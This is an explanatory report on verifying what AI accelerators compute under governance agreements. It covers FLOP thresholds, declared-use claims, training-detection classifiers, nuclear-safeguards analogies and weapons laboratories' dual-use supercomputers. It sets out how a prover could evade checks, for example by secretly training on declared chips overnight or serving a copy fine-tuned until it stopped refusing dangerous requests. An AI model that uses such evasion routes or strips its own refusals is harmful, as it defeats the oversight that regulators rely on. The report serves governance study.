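# General-purpose AI hardware and verifying what a chip is actually computing

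## What does it mean to verify what a chip is computing?

Workload verification means trying to establish, from outside a computer, what job it is running. In AI governance, the computers are accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of them running for months. That makes chips attractive to regulate, because an inspector can count them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space. But the same accelerator can run a chatbot one day, simulate the weather the next and train a new model the day after, and its appearance and location don't show which job it is running.

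The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes verification in general as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. One way to do this for chips is a declared-use agreement, in which a party states what its chips do and accepts checks on that statement. How good the checks could be depends on what they are checking, and "what the chip is doing" can mean at least four different things.

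### Training and inference

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. The unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computation, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Training is computation that changes the weights, and it proceeds in steps. Each step begins with a forward pass: the chip takes a batch of examples, say passages of text, and multiplies them through layer after layer of weights until a prediction comes out, for instance of the next word. The program compares the prediction with the real text and computes a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the prediction was. Then comes the backward pass. Starting from the loss and going back through the layers, the chip calculates for every weight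 how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity is the weight's gradient. Last comes the weight update, which in its simplest form is

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient).

A large run repeats this many thousands of times. When a run uses many chips at once, they usually have to share their gradients, so training also produces heavy traffic on the interconnect, the links between accelerators.

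Inference is the use of a finished model. It involves only the forward pass and doesn't change the weights. A chatbot runs one forward pass to produce a token (a word or fragment of a word), adds the token to the text so far, and runs another.

Training and inference share most of their arithmetic but differ in its proportion and sequence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the FLOP of the forward pass. For each multiplication a layer does in the forward pass, it does two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient for its own weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. A common rule of thumb for language models is two FLOP per weight per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP to process a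 token in inference and 6 × 10^11 to train on one.

Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference, because it has a model generate large amounts of text by inference and then trains on the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being reliable for governance.

### Prover, verifier and declaration

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The prover is the party whose chips are being examined, and the verifier is the party that wants assurance. A prover can be a company, or a state answering for the companies on its territory. A verifier can be a government or a third party. Before any checking starts, the prover declares which chips it owns and what it uses them for. The verifier then only has to look for places where the evidence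 and the declaration disagree, which is much easier than working out from scratch what the chips are being used for.

A declaration can be false. It can also be honest but describe a violation, as when a company declares that it has deployed a model and hopes nobody notices that the model lacked the required approval. Or it can be incomplete, either because declared chips do undeclared work or because the prover has chips it never mentioned. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover intent on cheating will pick whichever of these options carries the least risk of discovery, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

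### A site of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a company declares a site with 10,000 accelerators and states that they do inference only. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and that the site achieves 40% of that on average (its utilisation). Both figures are round assumptions. Faster chips shorten every date below and lower utilisation stretches it, in proportion. The site's working speed is

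10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the site performs about 10^25 FLOP in a month. It reaches 10^26 after 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. By the rule of thumb above, a month of this computation is enough for a model with 100 billion weights to process about 50 trillion tokens for users, or to train on about 17 trillion.

This site is small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that global AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre accelerator. If the chips in the example are roughly H100s, the site has one two-thousandth of that total.

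The number 10^26 matters because Executive Order 14110, issued in the US in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the weights and the results of adversarial safety tests. The order did not prohibit training above this threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The example site's peak is a tenth of that, 10^19, so the company would not have had to report the cluster, although a ten-month training run using the whole cluster would have produced a reportable model.

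President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The same number, 10^26, now appears in the laws of California and New York, while the European Union's law uses 10^25 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

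| Total FLOP | Where the line appears | Whole site training | 1,000 of its chips training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2023 US order, biological sequence models | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 | EU law | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^26 | 2023 US order; California; New York | 290 days | 8 years |

The right-hand column shows that if the company hid a tenth of its chips, they would take years to cross the verifier's threshold if it were 10^26, but less than a year if it were 10^25.

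The lower line now seems more relevant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. So the example site, though small, could do the arithmetic behind most of those models in under ten months. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN considered this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply fairly noted that the largest models could still have used more, but this doesn't help a regulator who is worried about the others.

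Models can also be judged by measures other than FLOP. A June 2026 executive order covers models based on their ability in cyber operations, to be measured with a classified benchmark, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers using a model's loss after its first stage of training. Either measure may track danger better than FLOP. But a verifier needs the model itself, or a trusted report on it, to use either one, whereas the number of chips and the number of days are enough to calculate an upper limit on FLOP.

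### Four claims about the same chip

The declaration for the example site could contain any of four claims, and a verifier might want to test each of them.

- **Location:** the chip exists and is where the prover said it would be.
- **Type:** the chip runs the declared type of workload, here inference.
- **Computation:** the chip runs exactly the declared computation, meaning this model, with these weights, on these inputs.
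- **Purpose:** the computation serves the declared end.

A company's location claim can be true while its type claim is false. Inspectors could visit the site, count 10,000 accelerators and match every serial number to the list, and the company could still switch 1,000 of the chips to training a new model each night, when customer traffic is low. Baker and colleagues call it a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used, and Rahman and Tajdari make the same point about chip registries and geolocation. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) treats knowing how the compute is used as the minimum a regulator needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes locating chips and ruling out a large training run separate goals, the second of which depends on achieving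 the first.

Now suppose the company does run only inference. It declares a model that has passed safety tests, but the chips hold a copy that somebody fine-tuned at another site until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. The copy has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a forward pass takes the same operations in the same order, and only the values differ. The type claim is still true, but the computation claim is false. A power meter would be little help here. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that devices measuring energy use and communication patterns cannot verify internal information about the computation.

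The declared purpose of a computation can be false even when the computation itself is reported accurately. Suppose a company truthfully declares the model, inputs and outputs, and a verifier who repeats the work gets identical results. The declared purpose is to find flaws in customers' software so that the customers can repair them, but one customer gives its list of flaws to a team that breaks into other people's networks. The computation would have been the same if that customer had been honest, so no measurement of the chip could have exposed the lie. A verifier would need evidence about who the customers are and what they did with the outputs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes claims about how AI is used among the things one might verify, such as whether a system is in use in healthcare, finance or the military.

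Confirming one of the four claims does not always confirm the others. A hospital that replaces its declared model with a newer one and forgets to update the paperwork has broken the computation claim, but its purpose claim is still true because it is still reading scans. A verifier could also confirm a computation without knowing which building it took place in. What a verifier needs to check depends on the rule. A cap on the size of training runs requires checking location and type, plus a count of chip-hours. A rule that only approved models may serve the public requires checking the computation claim, and a ban on military use requires checking the purpose claim. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with any of these rules doesn't settle whether the rule keeps anyone safe. For example, a verifier can establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations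 to train without establishing that a model below that limit is safe.

### False alarms and missed detections

Any real check on these claims will sometimes be wrong. It may report a violation when the prover complied (a false alarm) or fail to detect a violation that occurred (a missed detection).

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into training and everything else using readings the chip reports about itself. On runs it had not seen before, it recognised 98.9% of the training runs, missing about one in ninety, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other runs as training. Even good error rates like these mean little until one knows how rare violations are. Suppose the classifier gives one verdict per chip at the example site. If all 10,000 chips are doing inference, it flags about 306 of them. If 100 are secretly training, it flags 99 of those and 303 of the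 others, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips are actually training. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent from chip to chip, which is probably too simple, since 500 chips serving the same unusual model would tend to be misclassified together.

The classifier produces a probability that a chip is training, and the verifier has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold misses less training but raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator hunting for covert training to set a low threshold and accept the false alarms, and a cloud company to set a high one to avoid bothering legitimate customers. Between states, a false alarm could be an accusation of breaking a treaty, so Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier faced with ambiguous signs first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that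 a cluster pause or impose partial penalties.

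## How do AI chips differ from highly enriched uranium?

Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and states have spent decades checking how other states use it, so it is a natural comparison for checking chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) work through the comparison in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and call it encouraging but imperfect. How useful the comparison is depends on which part of the nuclear industry a chip resembles.

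### Chips as centrifuges

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a fast chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3–5%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more, and bomb designers generally want about 90%.

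Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. For uranium, miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a plant enriches it to a low or a high level. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model whose abilities fall below or above some threshold. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both products have safe and harmful uses.

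The paper also points out a flaw in this comparison. A chip processes data, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The paper adds that enriched uranium has a narrower range of possible uses than a highly capable model. A chip's range must be wider still, since it can also do work that involves no AI model.

They also note that both technologies have a numerical measure of quality: enrichment level for uranium and operations per watt for chips. Enrichment level is more useful to an inspector, because a rise from 4% to 90% rules out most peaceful explanations. More operations per watt makes a chip better at everything, including the permitted work.

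An enrichment plant is also easier to audit. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House what inspectors would need at a centrifuge plant. They would need constant access to the perimeter and measurements of the electricity and uranium going in, the declared product coming out, and the depleted leftovers, known as tails. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, quote the list in their appendix. It works because enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying any:

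uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails.

Suppose a plant secretly makes 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, the plant needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, nearly all of which becomes tails. The operator has to hide all of this material or falsify several measurements so that they agree with each other.

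A data centre turns electricity into heat whatever its chips are computing, and hidden training leaves no residue that an inspector could weigh afterwards. The closest equivalent to a material balance for uranium is an upper limit on FLOP, calculated from the number of chip-hours.

### What possession of enriched uranium reveals

A nuclear bomb needs little material. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that the figure allows for losses during processing and is not the same as a critical mass. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235, which a state would have to enrich further, it is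 75 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA also aims to detect a diversion in roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, according to a rule quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The rule assumes that the state already has the secret facilities and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The usual goals are one month for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for material in spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. Longer times may be acceptable where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

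A chip treaty could imitate both numbers. The example site of 10,000 accelerators would need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier would also need an answer within a month to catch a hidden run of that size in time. However, a threshold in FLOP would need regular revision. The physics behind the 25 kg does not change, whereas Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to keep lowering the cost of any given AI capability.

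Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses. Some research reactors use it as fuel, and some producers of medical isotopes have irradiated it to make molybdenum-99, which decays into a substance that hospitals use in diagnostic scans. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes was in weapons or available for them. The remaining 140 tonnes included reserves for naval and research reactors and American material awaiting dilution. The update gives no separate figure for medical isotopes.

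States without nuclear weapons held only about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, or at most 160 significant quantities. Germany, for example, reported 0.42 tonnes in research reactors for 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Some operators are trying to stop using the material. Kazakhstan is developing low-enriched fuel for its IGR research reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

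This scarcity makes possession informative. Finding an item is evidence of wrongdoing to the extent that guilty owners are more likely than innocent ones to have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one owner in a hundred is doing something forbidden, and that all the guilty owners have the suspicious item. If one innocent owner in a thousand also has it, finding it raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 91%. If half the innocent owners have it, finding it raises that probability only to about 2%. A secret stock of 25 kg of highly enriched uranium is close to the first case, and a hall full of accelerators is close to the second.

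IPFM reports that all the highly enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons is under safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection by which the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, check that nobody diverts it. In such a state, an undeclared stock is a violation whatever its purpose. An AI treaty could similarly make it a violation to own undeclared chips. Inspectors could then look for those chips, but the rule wouldn't help them check what declared chips are computing, and most of the computing would presumably happen on declared chips.

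### The exception for submarine fuel

In one situation, the nuclear rules do rely heavily on what a state says its material is for. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement covers material in "peaceful nuclear activities", but Article 14 allows a state to use nuclear material for military purposes other than nuclear weapons, such as naval propulsion, under an arrangement with the agency, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) explains. The usual safeguards can then stop applying to the fuel while the vessel uses it.

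Australia is the leading case. Under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to open negotiations on an Article 14 arrangement (IAEA, 2024). The talks were still going on in June 2026, covering how to treat the new facilities and how to draw the boundaries within which inspectors account for material, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 11* (2026). Inspectors had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples.

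The arrangement was still unfinished in September. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the three partners promised that it would go to the IAEA's Board of Governors once Australia and the agency's staff had agreed on it. They were answering China, which keeps putting the matter on the Board's agenda. The objection, as stated in a paper that the IAEA circulated to its members, is that the programme would transfer weapon-grade uranium on a large scale to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. The partners reply that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permits transfers at any level of enrichment if the purpose isn't weapons, and that inspectors will still be able to confirm that Australia has diverted nothing.

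Brazil is also working with the agency on special procedures for its own naval programme, according to the Australian Permanent Mission's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. South Korea gave notice in September 2026 that it wanted to begin Article 14 consultations. An article in InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for later states.

This is probably the most instructive part of nuclear law for a declared-use agreement on chips. The material is dangerous, its owner has a legitimate reason to keep the details of its use secret, and the verifier has to accept some version of the owner's account. Three and a half years of negotiation over eight submarines have not yet produced a text. Even here, inspectors can account for the physical fuel before it enters a reactor and after it comes out, whereas an accelerator looks the same after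 a secret job as it did before.

### Why states accepted nuclear inspections

Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation of why states can verify limits on some technologies and not on others. Almost every military technology has civilian counterparts, so in their view calling a technology "dual use" explains little. They ask two further questions about each technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. An observer can judge it by the technology's physical properties, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same development process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, a verifier has to look more closely to detect cheating.

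The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on how much each additional use costs. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will also see much else, such as other weapons or commercial secrets. High integration therefore makes intrusive inspection risky to allow, even when low distinguishability makes it necessary.

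The theory predicts a different outcome for each of the four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe tested it on 24 weapon technologies. Some changed character over time and count more than once, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Niche | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections risk exposing secrets, but states can limit them or rely on their own intelligence. 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft |
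| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection is difficult, but intrusive inspection is often tolerable. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | "Dead zone": inspection is both necessary and unacceptable. 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones |

Nuclear technology is in the bottom left-hand cell. Vaynman and Volpe code it as hard to distinguish, even though enriched uranium itself reveals a lot, because they consider the whole production process, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can carry on enriching it for bombs. In 1967 Philip Farley of the US State Department described a problem that also applies to data centres. Governments could often locate nuclear facilities by themselves, he wrote, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

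Nuclear inspection was tolerable because nuclear technology is so isolated. It is used to make electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, usually at sites away from everything else. A foreign inspector in a nuclear plant learns about the nuclear programme and very little about the army or the car industry. West German officials did worry in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but only on nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, since the Soviets would then have less reason to attack.

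A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets rather than to better spy satellites.

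The evidence for the theory is suggestive but not strong. The same two people devised the categories and coded the cases, and one cell contains only two episodes. In the nuclear cell, two of the six episodes (early firearms and hypersonic vehicles) neither support nor contradict the prediction. The evidence from the dead zone looks more convincing, since the only agreement to emerge there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. But other factors also prevent agreements, and Vaynman and Volpe say they don't think technology alone decides the outcome.

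### Where AI chips fall

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so a verifier would need access to the systems' inner workings. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armies and economies that states would refuse that access. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", which seems stronger than their own caution about technology justifies.

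It is also a prediction about AI systems rather than about chips. In their appendix, they do rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same as electricity and the internal combustion engine. But these are quick, illustrative scores for technologies left out of the 24 because they are not weapons or weapon platforms. They warn against counting such cases in the theory's favour, because states never seriously considered limiting these technologies and had little to gain by it. The absence of a semiconductor treaty therefore isn't evidence that verification would have failed.

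Nobody in this literature has coded AI accelerators specifically, but the same criteria can be applied to them. Their military and civilian uses are less distinguishable than those of nuclear technology, because both kinds of user can buy the same chip from the same factory and put it in the same kind of building. They are also faster to convert. A state with a civilian nuclear programme still has to enrich its uranium further or separate plutonium, and then build a weapon, whereas a data centre can change jobs by loading different software.

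Integration is less clear-cut. Accelerators serve a huge range of customers, which counts as high integration. But the ones that matter most for frontier training are housed by the thousand in large, power-hungry buildings, where an inspector would see no tanks or shipyards. Physically, a big data centre is nearly as isolated as a nuclear plant. Inspecting the computations could reveal much more, because one building may hold the work of banks, hospitals and a defence ministry. Whether chips belong in the dead zone therefore depends a lot on whether a verifier can check the work without reading it.

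The inspection of German factories after the First World War resembles the chip problem more closely than uranium does. Allied inspectors had to make sure that about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods, were not producing arms. They had orders to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for war, but many machines could do either job, and the firm Rhein-Metall managed to produce artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had the authority of the victors and could walk in and look at the machines, but they still struggled to tell what the machines were for.

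### What the analogy can still support

Sastry and colleagues mostly want to borrow accounting measures from nuclear control: serial numbers, export controls, inspections, and records of who makes the chips and where they end up. They don't claim that inspectors could determine a chip's purpose the way they measure uranium enrichment. Chips may even be better suited to this kind of accounting, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

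They also concede that chips emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. They acknowledge that the nuclear system is a patchwork because it took decades of hard political fights and grew largely in response to crises, and that North Korea built its bombs despite it. In the system's favour, they cite the low number of nuclear-armed states, the large amount of nuclear power the world has produced and the absence of nuclear terrorism.

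That record deserves some weight, but inspections can easily get too much credit for it. By IPFM's figures, only about 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium are under international safeguards. The rest belongs to nuclear-armed states that guard it themselves and mostly don't let anyone else check it. The system has been fairly good at confirming that countries with very little of the material are not building bombs. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to cover the countries with the most chips, and the IAEA's success elsewhere is little evidence of whether they would agree to that.

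For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capability. For example, states could agree not to carry out certain attacks and watch for violations, which wouldn't require knowing what each chip was computing. They acknowledge, however, that states could respond only after the damage was done.

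## Which scientific and nuclear-weapons work runs on the same chips?

Many supercomputers use AI chips for work other than AI. TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 277 that used accelerators in June 2026, up from 255 six months earlier. Of these, 107 used Nvidia Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), 62 used older Nvidia Ampere chips, and 32 used AMD Instinct chips. Some machines on the list are used to model the climate, and others to model nuclear weapons.

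### Climate, fusion, materials and drugs

Many scientific simulations work in roughly the same way. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid of cells. Each cell holds a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and wind speed. The program uses the laws of physics to calculate how these numbers will change over the next few minutes, given the conditions in neighbouring cells, and repeats this step until it has covered decades. Accelerators suit this work because they can update thousands of cells at once.

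DKRZ, Germany's climate computing centre, has a system built from Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Each chip joins a Hopper GPU to a central processing unit (CPU), the ordinary kind of processor. TOP500 (2025) ranked the system the third most energy-efficient supercomputer in the world. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, bought the same kind of chip for its Venado supercomputer. In its first year Venado was used for work on new materials, disease treatment and the resilience of electricity grids, according to LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025).

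The other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, also ran some civilian work on its largest machine, El Capitan, before the classified work began. LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) describes how one team used it to predict the structures of more than 41 million proteins, which was both an AI workload and a scientific one. The results are helping researchers develop OpenFold3, an open-source alternative to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 that drug researchers can use to study how molecules fit together. Another team built a tsunami warning system that LLNL (2026) calls 10 billion times faster than existing methods.

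El Capitan also supports research on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. One such experiment at Livermore released a record 8.6 megajoules in April 2025. The results could help in designing a power station, but the laboratory also uses these experiments to gather data for certifying nuclear weapons. An inspector could therefore know that a workload was a fusion simulation and still not know whether it was civilian.

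### Why weapons laboratories simulate

The United States ended underground nuclear explosive testing in 1992 but kept its weapons. In 1995 it started the Stockpile Stewardship Program to check by other means that the weapons are still safe and would still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the program, traces the El Capitan supercomputer back to that decision (NNSA, 2024). The laboratories do non-nuclear experiments and use large computer programs, known as codes, to calculate what those experiments can't show directly.

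The codes model how materials age and how they behave under extreme conditions. They also help assess whether a manufacturing flaw matters and whether a weapon would survive a hostile environment. Many are "multi-physics" codes, which simulate several processes at once, such as material movement and heat transfer. The laboratories also run large batches of similar simulations and estimate how uncertain the predicted performance is. LLNL (2024) also lists work on two warheads under development, the W87-1 and the W93, among El Capitan's planned uses.

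According to the reference page *El Capitan*, the machine has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips and draws up to 34.8 megawatts. Each chip combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package. The machine's theoretical peak is 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 × 10^18 FLOP per second, in 64-bit arithmetic. It reaches 1.809 exaflops on High Performance Linpack, the TOP500 benchmark, which involves solving a huge set of linear equations. That ranks it second in the world, behind the Chinese machine LineShine, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November. A Livermore official told AFCEA, a defence communications association, that El Capitan was about 20 times faster than its predecessor and had made three-dimensional design much quicker.

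Both laboratories pair a classified machine with an open one that uses similar hardware.

| Machine | Main chips | Work |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | Classified since 2025 |
| Tuolumne, Livermore | A smaller system of similar design | Unclassified science |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Open science, then classified since 2025 |
| Mission, Los Alamos (classified production due March 2028) | Nvidia Rubin GPUs and 2,300 separate Vera CPUs | Classified only |
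| Vision, Los Alamos (due 2027–28) | Nvidia Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs | Materials, energy, biomedicine and AI |

Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that El Capitan and Tuolumne are in the same data centre. An inspector who knew only the building and the type of chip could tell El Capitan, the weapons machine, from Tuolumne, the one for open science, only by size.

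### AI on the classified machines

The weapons laboratories have also started running large AI models on these machines. By August 2025 Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network for researchers at all three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos says Venado's new work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Livermore hosts open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own hardware. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) lists them as available in both the laboratory's classified and unclassified zones.

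The laboratories also intend to train models. LLNL's plans for El Capitan included AI assistants trained on classified data. At Los Alamos, Mission will have three parts, according to LANL's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026). Ranger, made of CPUs, will run the most complex weapons simulations. Sandstone, made of Rubin GPUs, will run medium-sized simulations and train AI models, including ones with more than 500 billion weights. Starlight, which connects the same GPUs in groups of 72 with very fast links, will mainly run frontier models but also do some simulation.

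A model with 500 billion weights is large enough to matter to a regulator. Training one on 3.3 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token.

### Can number formats separate simulation from AI?

Simulation and AI differ in how precisely they calculate. A floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation, in which some bits store the digits and others store the position of the point. Traditional simulation uses 64 bits per number, enough for about 16 decimal digits. AI mostly uses 16 or 8 bits, and sometimes only 4. The common 16-bit format gives about three decimal digits, and the usual 4-bit format can represent only 15 values.

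Simulations need the extra digits because each step starts from the result of the last one, so errors can build up. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050. A simulation that kept time by adding one second at each step would get stuck after 34 minutes. With 64 bits, that would take about 285 million years. AI models tolerate rounding much better because each output depends on many weights, and small rounding errors tend to cancel out.

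If weapons simulation needed fast 64-bit arithmetic and AI did not, an agreement could treat the chips used for each as separate kinds. Chipmakers have moved partway toward such a split by reducing 64-bit circuitry in AI chips, since it takes up space that could be used for AI. According to Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its matrix units, whereas a Blackwell Ultra, a chip three years newer, can do only about 1.25 trillion. Nvidia partly reversed the cut in its Rubin chip, which can do about 33 trillion.

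However, a program can build 64-bit results out of low-precision arithmetic. Ozaki and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2012, and it resembles long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a device that accepts only two-digit numbers, one can split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, do four small multiplications, and add the results in the right places:

(12 × 56 × 10,000) + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + (34 × 78) = 7,006,652.

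The Ozaki scheme splits each number in a matrix (a table of numbers) into pieces with fewer digits, then multiplies the pieces on the units that chipmakers built for AI. These small products are exact, so their total can be as accurate as an ordinary 64-bit result. The drawback is that the number of small multiplications rises roughly with the square of the number of pieces.

A later version, Ozaki-II, works with remainders instead. To find 12 × 13, for example, it could calculate just the answer's remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which are 2, 2 and 0. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 156. In the basic form, each divisor needs one low-precision multiplication, so the work grows in proportion to the number of divisors.

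These methods work on real chips. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, performed 64-bit matrix multiplication on an Nvidia RTX Blackwell GPU without using its 64-bit floating-point instructions. Earlier versions of the scheme used 8-bit integers and were already faster than the built-in 64-bit units on some GPUs. Nvidia then reduced 8-bit integer performance in Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, so Uchino and Ozaki (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, moved Ozaki-II to 8-bit floating-point units. In August, *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extended the approach to 4-bit units, and *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) developed the 8-bit version further in September. A manufacturer would struggle to block emulation without removing the units that make a chip good at AI.

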